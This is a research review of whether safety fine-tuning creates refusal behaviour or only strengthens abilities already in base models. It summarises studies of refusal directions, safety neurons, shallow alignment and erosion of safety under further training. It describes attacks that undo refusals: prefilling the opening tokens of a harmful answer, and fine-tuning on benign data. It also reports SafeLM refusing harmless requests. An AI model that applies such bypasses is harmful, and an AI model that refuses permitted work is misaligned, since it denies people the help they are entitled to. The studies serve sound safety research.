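The capability claim is that a base model could already do whatever its fine-tuned version does, given some prompt or small intervention. Testing this for safety means asking separately whether the base model recognises harmful requests, whether it can refuse them, and whether it is disposed to refuse them. A model might represent bank robberies and bank loans differently, and write a good refusal when the prompt contains examples of refusals, yet answer a plain question about robbing a bank. That model has the knowledge and the ability but lacks the disposition. Fine-tuning obviously changes dispositions, so the capability claim depends on knowledge and ability.

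### Recognising harmful requests

Base models seem to recognise harm fairly well. Weng and colleagues found that probes can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before any fine-tuning. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) had earlier argued that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. Its evidence came from simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Their accuracy was close to chance at the input, where the last token has received no information from the others, but nearly 100% within the early layers. They could succeed this early simply because harmful prompts contain different words.

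How well a probe separates harmful from harmless requests depends heavily on the test prompts. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight chat models. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. With prompts from other collections, the figure was 83–96%, and it was 67–93% when the harmless prompts were written to look harmful. The probes had partly learned to detect the prompts' source, and probes on base models may well do the same.

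Cao and colleagues also provide good evidence that a model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones while refusing fewer of the harmful ones. They fine-tuned the chat models further on harmless data, producing 138 new models, of which 84 became noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests. At the end of the request, the original probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as before in all 138 models. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, and to 87% in the rest.

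The probe results at the two positions also differ in the original chat models. Just before the answer, the probes flagged 47–83% of harmless prompts that look harmful, which chat models often refuse. At the end of the request, they flagged only 1–6% of these prompts, but they also missed 49–73% of the harmful requests from new collections. The activations just before the answer therefore seem to reflect an inclination to refuse, while those at the end of the request seem to reflect the request's content.

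### Refusals by base models

Base models also refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted answers that opened with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were refusing selectively and had some of the disposition to refuse harmful requests as well as the ability.

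In two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusal seemed to work the same way before and after fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues took refusal directions from both versions of each model and added them to the base model's activations, which raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Erasing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism.

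However, both of these models appeared after ChatGPT, and their pretraining data may have included text that ChatGPT wrote. If so, they could have learned to refuse from another company's safety training. Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When they added the base model's own refusal direction, the model often replied that it did not understand the request or could not help. Erasing a single direction did not stop it from refusing. In this model, fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism much more than in the other two.

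These "incompetent refusals" make the 48% harder to interpret. Kissane and colleagues' best guess is that the refusals come from internet text, where people often write that they can't help because they don't know how. A model that has learned to write such sentences can refuse a request, but not because the request is harmful.

Commenters on the post also questioned whether newer base models still count as base models. According to its technical report, Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was pretrained on data that included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. One comment adds a test of Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers, and 100% after a two-sentence introduction describing a helpful, polite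 AI assistant. The introduction did not mention safety, so the result fits the persona view. But many of these refusals were also incompetent, and without a refusal rate for harmless requests, we can't rule out that the model refused everything.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked which neurons safety training uses and whether those neurons can also make a base model safer. They trained each of three base models on ordinary conversations, and then with DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful answers. They ranked the MLP neurons by how much their activations had changed during DPO.

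To test whether the highest-ranking neurons cause safe behaviour, they used activation patching and repeated it for every token of the answer:

1. Run the safe model on the prompt and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the less safe model on the same prompt, but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones. All other neurons work as usual.
3. Add the token that the second model predicts to the prompt, and repeat until the answer is complete.

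If the less safe model gives safe answers after patching, the chosen neurons carry enough information to produce them. The table shows the results of patching 20,000 neurons. The scores come from a model trained to judge harmfulness, and lower scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Share of neurons | Base | Base, patched | After conversation training | Same, patched | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
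| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 2.2 | −7.2 | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −1.6 | −9.4 | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 1.1 | −8.1 | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as about 5% of the neurons restoring 90% of the safety. The 90% figure applies to the models with conversation training, and it compares the patched score with the DPO score without subtracting the safety these models already had. Gemma, for example, scored −8.2 before patching, which was already 60% of the DPO score. Patching closed 102%, 97% and 81% of the gap that DPO closed in the three models. In the base models, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between the base and DPO scores. Patching the same number of random neurons had no effect.

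A base model can produce much safer answers when a small share of its neurons are given the activations they have in a safe model. But the safe model supplies those activations at every token, and they may encode whether to refuse. The base model might contribute little more than the ability to word the response.

The training method makes the result more favourable to the capability claim. Chen and colleagues left the original weights alone and trained only a multiplier for each activation in the MLPs. A multiplier of zero switches a neuron off, as a mask does, but other multipliers can increase a neuron's contribution or reverse its sign. The safe model therefore has the same neurons with rescaled outputs, and this rescaling was enough for a large improvement in safety. Training that can change every weight may work differently.

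Chen and colleagues also found nearly the same safety neurons each time they repeated the training, with more than 95% overlap across five random seeds. Yu and colleagues' refusal masks agreed much less. Masks from separate searches on the same model had an overlap of only 0.26 (the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in at least one). That is still far above the 0.004 expected by chance for masks that each keep 0.74% of the neurons. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by how much a particular training procedure changed their activations, while Yu and colleagues accepted any set that was enough to produce refusals, and a network may contain many such sets.

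Yu and colleagues also followed a refusal mask through the early stages of safety training, starting each search from the previous stage's mask. The overlap between neighbouring stages fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 stages, and the base model's mask overlapped by about 0.60 with those found after several stages. Much of the original mechanism apparently remained in use while training added some neurons and dropped others. But because each search started from the previous mask, these figures probably overstate how much stayed the same.

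Safety training that changed only the base model's refusal neurons cut harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from about 50% to under 6%. Training the same number of random neurons instead cut the rate to 20.3%, averaged over four runs. Targeting the refusal neurons clearly helped, but training random ones achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so safety training can reduce harmful answers without directly changing the refusal neurons.

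### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities became popular in 2023 through two results about general helpfulness. LIMA, which named the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples and obtained a strong instruction-following assistant. URIAL got a base model to follow instructions without any fine-tuning, by putting an explanation of the task and a few example answers in the prompt.

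Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat both results as evidence that a short program can adapt a pretrained model. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. By this measure, the more that access to a model's weights shortens the program, the more the model already contains about the task.

With a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on school mathematics, while none of the pretrained models scored above 29.6% without adaptation. High scores depended on pretraining. Olmo 3 7B scored 67.6% with the best program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for it, but the same network with random weights scored 1.1% with its best program.

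Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance often keeps improving well beyond the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that "superficial" is a matter of degree that depends on the target performance, because a model may need very little information to reach 70% and far more to reach 90%.

This framework gives a fairly precise way to separate ability from disposition. A model's disposition is what it does without any added program, and its ability is what it can do with a short one. Fine-tuning could therefore matter a great deal without teaching a model anything new, by making behaviour that used to require a program happen by default. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a pattern like this in mathematics and instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, whereas base models kept improving with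 much longer ones. Part of the effect may simply be due to post-training having included training data for both tests.

A safety version of the measurement would have to score useful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. Otherwise, a one-line program that always refused would get a perfect score without using a model. The length of the shortest program that does well on such a test would show how much of the ability to refuse selectively is already in the base model.

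### What fine-tuning seems to add

Direct comparisons of base and fine-tuned models have had mixed results. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate factual knowledge, they patched activations from a true statement into a false one and recorded where this made the model more likely to call the false statement true. The locations were almost the same in the base and post-trained models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for the Llama models.

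Du and colleagues then patched activations between the models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the trained model, but those from the trained model often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that training keeps the old representations of facts and develops some new ones that the base model can't use.

The direction that separates true from false statements hardly changed. When applied to the final chat model, a probe trained on the base model recognised true statements about cities 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the chat model itself. The refusal directions of the base model and its trained versions, by contrast, had very low cosine similarity. The table shows how often three Llama models refused harmless requests after Du and colleagues added various refusal directions.

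| Direction added | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the supervised model | – | 100% | 98% |
| From the final chat model | – | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues take this as evidence that training changes the refusal direction. The base model's direction has almost no effect in the final chat model but still works well in the supervised model, so the size of the change depends on the training. The supervised model comes from a separate project and is not an earlier stage of the chat model.

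The base direction may also be a poor measure of refusal. It comes from comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and this base model refused only 21% of the harmful ones. The difference may therefore mostly represent harmful content rather than refusal. Erasing this direction from the base model reduced refusals only slightly, from 21% to 17%.

The results are compatible with those of Kissane and colleagues, who mostly tested the opposite transfer. A chat model's refusal direction can work in a base model if the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal. Fine-tuning may add a reliable way of producing the signal when a request is harmful.

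*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) makes a stronger claim that the refusal gate is new, calling it a "fresh post-training construction". In OLMo 3 7B, an early form of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final one, about twice that of a matched control. The base model therefore had a weak precursor, but the early direction accounts for only 2.4% of the final direction's squared length.

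The paper also tested what the gate responds to by exchanging parts of the activations between 42 pairs of closely matched requests. Exchanging more morality-related directions had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction for harm. The final gate therefore seems to use only a small part of the model's information about right and wrong. This test covered only OLMo, and a less direct check on Llama suggested the opposite.

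### Crosscoders

The comparisons so far begin with a particular behaviour. A crosscoder can search more widely, because it learns a set of features that describes the activations of two models at once. For an input x, it calculates a strength fⱼ(x) for each feature j and uses the same strengths to reconstruct both models' activations:

base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)·bⱼ
chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ(x)·cⱼ

The directions bⱼ and cⱼ represent the feature in the base and chat models. If bⱼ has zero length and cⱼ does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, as we would expect if fine-tuning had added it.

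But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original method greatly overstates the number of new features. To keep descriptions simple, the method penalises the length of each direction, which can erase a feature that is weak in the base model. Suppose a feature's true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, its strength is 1, and the method minimises the squared error plus 0.2 times the length. The best solution shortens each direction by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0, so the feature looks entirely new even though the base model had it.

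The crosscoder can also make a concept look new in the chat model when the base model's activations already contain it. This can happen if the two models divide up the same information differently. The crosscoder may then reconstruct the concept from several other features in the base model, but assign it a feature specific to the chat model.

Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method assigned only to the chat model failed. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise length, and most of its chat-only features passed. Several concerned refusal, including one that was active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people.

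They also tested whether these features affect the chat model's answers. They added features to the base model's activations in a middle layer, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and compared the predictions with those of the full chat model. Of the 3,176 features most specific to the chat model, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. These tokens are close to where Cao and colleagues found that the tendency to refuse could change without a loss of knowledge.

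This is good evidence that fine-tuning changes something specific about refusal, but it does not refute the capability claim. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. For example, a base model might represent refusal when a character in a novel turns down a bribe, and the chat model might use the same representation when a user asks for help with a crime. Their analysis also covered only one layer of each model, and even the full set of features did not explain all of the difference in predictions.

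### Does reinforcement learning create new behaviour?

Researchers who study reasoning disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. One way to find out is to give the base model many attempts. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 90% would make the model far more useful without necessarily teaching it anything new.

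There is little dispute that base models can produce plain refusals before fine-tuning. Those that Yu and colleagues tested refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests on one benchmark, so reinforcement learning would have plenty of refusals to reward. However, an average of 16% could mean that a model refuses every harmful request 16% of the time, or that it always refuses 16% of the requests and never refuses the rest. Only in the first case would further attempts eventually produce a refusal for every request. Sampling many responses to each request would distinguish the two cases.

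Giving a model many attempts can also make an ability look better than it is. With enough attempts, a model that refuses at random will refuse every harmful request at least once, but it will also refuse every harmless one. A fair test would require the model to refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one in the same attempt.

The disagreement matters more for models that reason about written rules before they answer. Such a model has to recall the relevant rule, work out how it applies, notice any exceptions and then act on its conclusion. If a base model managed each step 10% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four about once in 10,000 attempts. If training raised each step to 90%, it would complete all four about 66% of the time.

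Whether this counts as a new skill depends on how we define one. The base model could already perform every step, so the capability claim holds in a weak sense. But it almost never combined the steps, and a small intervention might not make it do so. The earlier formula for reinforcement learning assumes ideal training, whereas a real run can reward only the answers the model produces. If good reasoning about a rule almost never occurs, training has to build it up from partial successes or start from written examples. The claim that fine-tuning only selects existing behaviour is therefore more convincing for refusals than for careful judgement.

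### Putting safe behaviour into pretraining

Developers can also change what a base model learns by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data or adding examples of safe behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds regular safety reflections to pretraining. On a test of attempts to elicit harmful text, the baseline base model failed 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for the model trained with reflections and 1.01% for a variant of the method. None of these models had received supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement came from pretraining.

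Safe pretraining can have the same side effects as safety fine-tuning. The paper reports that SafeLM, another model with safety measures in its pretraining, tended to refuse harmless requests. It declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and it would not help with a diaper advertisement because the product was for children. The model had not learned to recognise harm reliably, and later training would have to correct that.

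The capability claim therefore depends partly on how developers built the base model. Fine-tuning has more safe behaviour to draw on if the pretraining data already contain safety reflections, example refusals or another assistant's answers. The same fine-tuning might then mostly strengthen an existing mechanism in one model and have to build much of it in another, as Kissane and colleagues suspect happened with Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1. To measure pretraining's contribution, researchers would need to apply the same safety training to base models that differ only in how much safe behaviour their pretraining data contained.

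## What does fragile safety show?

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens refusals that a base model could already write, a small further change might weaken them again. Chat models often continue a harmful answer once it has begun, and modest further training can make them refuse less, even when the training data is harmless. Both kinds of fragility seem to support the selection account, but each has several possible explanations.

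### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base models with their chat versions one token at a time. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then gave both models each request along with the first part of its answer. At every position they measured how differently the two models predicted the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

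D = Σ p(v)·log[p(v)/q(v)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens v, where p is the chat model's probability and q is the base model's. D is zero when the predictions are identical. If an answer can open in only two ways, and the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the chat model 99% of the time, D is about 2.2 at the opening. If the two models continue from that opening in nearly the same way, D is close to zero at every later position.

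In the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, the chat models' predictions diverged from the base models' much more at the first few tokens than later. The chat models had learned not to start a harmful answer, but once one was under way they predicted the rest of it much as the base models did. Consistent with this, the Llama 2 chat model almost never answered a harmful request on its own, but it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

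The reverse also works, in that making a base model start its answer with a short refusal phrase reduces harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without such a phrase and 2–16% with one, depending on the phrase. For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4% to 1–14%. Base models can evidently continue a refusal once it has been started, which supports the capability claim. But the researchers made the decision to refuse by supplying the opening, so the test doesn't show whether the base model could make that decision well.

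### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't push a model to learn anything deeper than an opening refusal. The example answers people write don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so the grader never penalises that part.

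In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that the training signal from later tokens becomes negligible when the base model is nearly certain of them, in both supervised training and DPO. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the magnitude is 0.95, but it falls to 0.02 for a later word whose probability is 0.98 because the sentence has become predictable.

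Real base models predict the next token with less certainty than the proof assumes. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at roughly 0.5, which still leaves half of the maximum training signal. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are acceptable. If so, much of the remaining signal probably teaches the model how to phrase a refusal rather than whether to refuse.

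In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that in reinforcement learning, the training signal at each token depends on how much that token changes the expected harm of the finished answer. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are harmful and the first token determines whether an answer is harmful. The variance of harm is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it comes from the first token, and later tokens receive no signal. Now suppose 80% of answers open by complying, but a quarter of those later turn into refusals. The share of harmful answers is still 60%, but the first token accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.24. Later tokens account for the other 0.15, so training can act on them.

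Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective and that more data or better optimisation wouldn't deepen it. The proof concerns answers that the model writes itself. It applies less directly to DPO, which also lowers the probability of rejected answers that the model might never write, including their later tokens. With DPO, shallow alignment may come partly from the data. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that the early tokens often distinguish a preferred answer from a rejected one. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weakness at later positions to a training signal that fades as the answer goes on.

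### Shallow in text, in layers or in weights

"Shallow" in these studies refers to a position in the answer, not to how many layers or weights training changed. Every token passes through all the layers and uses the same weights, so small changes throughout a network could affect mainly the first token, and a change to the last layer alone could affect every token. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights, yet its effect on refusals can be concentrated in the opening words.

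The training method affects how refusal is spread across a model's layers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with 8 to 9 billion weights in three ways: supervised training on plain example answers, supervised training on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and a preference method called ORPO. In the Llama and Qwen models, the refusal direction was strongest between about layers 22 and 30 after plain supervised training or ORPO. After training with reasoning, it strengthened gradually through the whole network.

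A model's activations can also register harm far into an answer, even while the model continues the answer much as the base model would. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations partway through harmful answers, after inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. It reports that harmful and harmless text became easier to separate at these markers as the answer went on, and that activations on the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

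The concentration on early tokens doesn't favour a mask over a gate or a network-wide shift. All three change the weights, and the changed weights apply at every token. Each could have its main effect at the point where the model either refuses or complies.

### Training safety to go deeper

To extend safety further into the answer, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests. The training answers often began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content, then switched to a refusal. The researchers also included ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers, to preserve its other behaviour. The training increased the model's divergence from the base model at later positions. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 2.8–4.5% of cases, down from 42.1–57.0%. Its win rate in a test of general helpfulness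 fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The model probably already knew what a refusal is and which requests are harmful, since a few hundred examples could hardly have taught it this. The examples probably taught it to use these existing abilities at a new point in the text.

Young's own remedy has the same character. It adds a penalty whenever the model fails to turn back towards a refusal partway through a harmful answer. If p₀ is the base model's probability of turning back at some token and β is the strength of the penalty there, the best new probability is

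σ( log[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + β )

where σ is the function from the DPO formula. With β = 5, a probability of 1% becomes 60%, but a probability of one in a million becomes only 0.015%. Like ordinary reinforcement learning, the method works poorly where the base model almost never gives the desired answer.

More recent methods show that the shallowness of safety training depends on how developers train. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages. Across three models, this training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and 2.7 times as much between positions 20 and 100. Young warns that changes at later positions may be incidental, because all positions share the same weights and training on the first token also alters predictions for the fiftieth. But the staged models were also better at resisting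 the continuation of an unsafe answer that had already begun, so at least some of the later change affected safety.

In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request, commits to a decision, and then replies. The trained and untrained versions diverge throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and then gradually converge. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. This fits Young's analysis well, since the effect of training moved with the decision, which in ordinary chat models comes at the opening of the answer.

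### Losing safety through harmless training

Further training on harmless data weakens safety by very different amounts in different models. Qi and colleagues found that the share of harmful answers from Llama 2's chat model rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, to 15.4% after training on database queries and to 3.3% after training on school mathematics. In Gemma's chat model, the share started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% after training on such tasks.

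When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens of each answer during this training, Llama 2's rates stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%. It learned to summarise almost as well as it had without the penalty, although its mathematics score was 37.4% rather than 41.7%. Most of the lost safety had therefore come from changes to how answers began.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger safety losses in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested the published chat models and versions with extra safety training that had given no harmful answers on the benchmark. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 60% to 86%. Choosing the examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data often lowered the rate, but it stayed above 52%, so a few examples that happened to resemble harmful data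 can't have been the whole cause.

This training also damaged other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama versions fell from 63–69% to 47–55%, and then to about 28–31% after 5,000 examples (guessing gives 25%). Low-rank updates damaged safety much less, with 0.1–24.5% harmful answers after 100 examples, but safety continued to erode as the data grew. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish an early, sudden failure from a slower drift.

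The early failure was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The damaged Llama model still had a signal for refusal words that rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher.

Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the last layers, which they describe as routing harmful content to a refusal. In one test, they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. But almost no computation follows the final layer, so copying its activations would restore nearly all of that preference no matter where the damage was. They also estimated how sensitive refusals were to changes in one of the final layer's weight matrices. That sensitivity rose 11-fold after the harmless training,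 while the sensitivity of answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold. This is better evidence that the final layer became a weak point, but it doesn't show that safety is located there.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical account of the slower drift. The first updates for a harmless task may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but the curvature of the task's loss then bends training towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the decline in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. This growth starts slowly, so it fits gradual erosion better than a collapse after 100 examples.

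### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a more general cause in the amounts of training data. They define "elasticity" as a model's tendency to return to its pretraining distribution, the pattern of text it learned to predict before fine-tuning.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, so training a model to predict a dataset also trains it to compress that dataset. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space by compressing the largest dataset best.

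Ji and colleagues consider a model pretrained on a large dataset, aligned on a smaller one, and then trained on a still smaller set of new data. They prove that as the new dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

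However, the theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular distribution for the data. The theorem therefore makes elasticity plausible but doesn't prove that fine-tuned models must have it.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour is harder than moving it back. They saved three snapshots during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier ones' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The target texts also differed between the two directions, so some of the difference may reflect how predictable the snapshots' answers were.

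The second prediction, rebound, is that models further from their pretrained behaviour return to it faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off, and they ended up less safe than the others. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when the task was to write positive film reviews.

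Rebound was stronger in larger models across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, and stronger after more pretraining across versions of TinyLlama trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The larger or longer-trained models also had a steeper initial decline and a slower later one. All of these models are small by current standards. The experiments also don't cleanly separate a return to pretrained behaviour from learning the new data, because the unsafe data themselves pushed the models towards unsafe answers.

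Tests with harmless data avoid that problem, but their evidence for rebound is mixed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the predicted rebound to a restoring force that is stronger in models that alignment has moved further. In Guo and colleagues' tests, models with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than the original chat models in all four comparisons. But models with about 10,000 extra examples were safer than those with 256 in all four, and safer than the originals in three, so more safety training doesn't always make safety easier to lose.

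### Knowledge that was never there

Quick recovery of a harmful ability could mean that the ability survived safety training, or only that it is easy to learn. Distinguishing the two requires comparison with a model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues used such a model in their experiments with plot twists, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one for dangerous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.

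They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities in these models.

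For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took a model trained on unfiltered data and suppressed the knowledge afterwards. Their main method was circuit breaking, a form of unlearning. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones, while preserving its activations on ordinary text. Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well.

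The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as existing safeguards applied after pretraining could withstand. Earlier work had typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. Because the text didn't concern biological threats, the circuit-broken models are unlikely to have learned the answers from it. The knowledge had probably remained in their weights, and circuit breaking had only made it harder to use.

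This strongly supports the capability claim for suppression after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues didn't compare filtering with refusal training, but it seems safe to extend the claim to ordinary refusal training, because that is even less designed to remove knowledge than unlearning is.

Even filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, because they kept their general ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data doesn't reliably make a model's good behaviour more durable. They suggest that specific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with requests can arise from almost any text. A base model will therefore probably be somewhat inclined to comply whatever its developers filter out, and safety training has to work against that inclination.

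### What the rival accounts predict

Each account of safety fine-tuning can explain why further training undoes it:

| View | How further training could undo safety | What else should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | Connections that safety training had switched off grow back | Those weights return towards their pretrained values |
| Gate | The gate responds less to harm, or a stronger push to comply outweighs it | Recognition of harm survives, and a few examples repair refusal |
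| Network-wide shift | New changes cancel part of a coordinated pattern | Safety declines gradually, and no small set of weights accounts for the loss |
| Persona | The new examples suggest a more obliging character | Other traits change too, depending on what the examples imply about the character |

The predictions in the middle column are nearly the same, so the fragility of safety is only weak evidence for one view over the other. Suppose safety is 90% likely to be easily lost on the mask view and 95% likely on the gate view. Observing that it is easily lost multiplies the odds in favour of a gate by only 1.06. By contrast, suppose knowledge is 90% likely to return after training on unrelated text if it is still in the weights, and 5% likely if it isn't. Observing that it returns multiplies the odds in favour of the capability claim by 18.

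The last column is more useful, but its evidence is incomplete. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal survives and that ten examples restore refusal, which fits a gate well. Cao and colleagues' finding that models refusing less could still recognise harmful requests also fits a gate well. But a mask that had only switched off a tendency to comply would leave recognition intact too, and ten examples might switch that tendency off again. The slow erosion under low-rank updates looks more like a network-wide shift, though a gate could also weaken gradually.

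On the persona view, 100 examples of an assistant that answers every question could suggest a character that never refuses. Emergent misalignment shows that fine-tuning on harmful data can change many traits at once, but the studies of harmless data mainly measured refusals and general ability. They also didn't test the mask view's most distinctive prediction, that the weights safety training shrank grow back as safety disappears.

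All four views make it harder to explain why safety is more durable in some models than in others. The same harmless training that raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 23.4% left Gemma's almost unchanged, and none of the views, whether of a mask, a gate, a shift or a persona, predicts which model would be more fragile.
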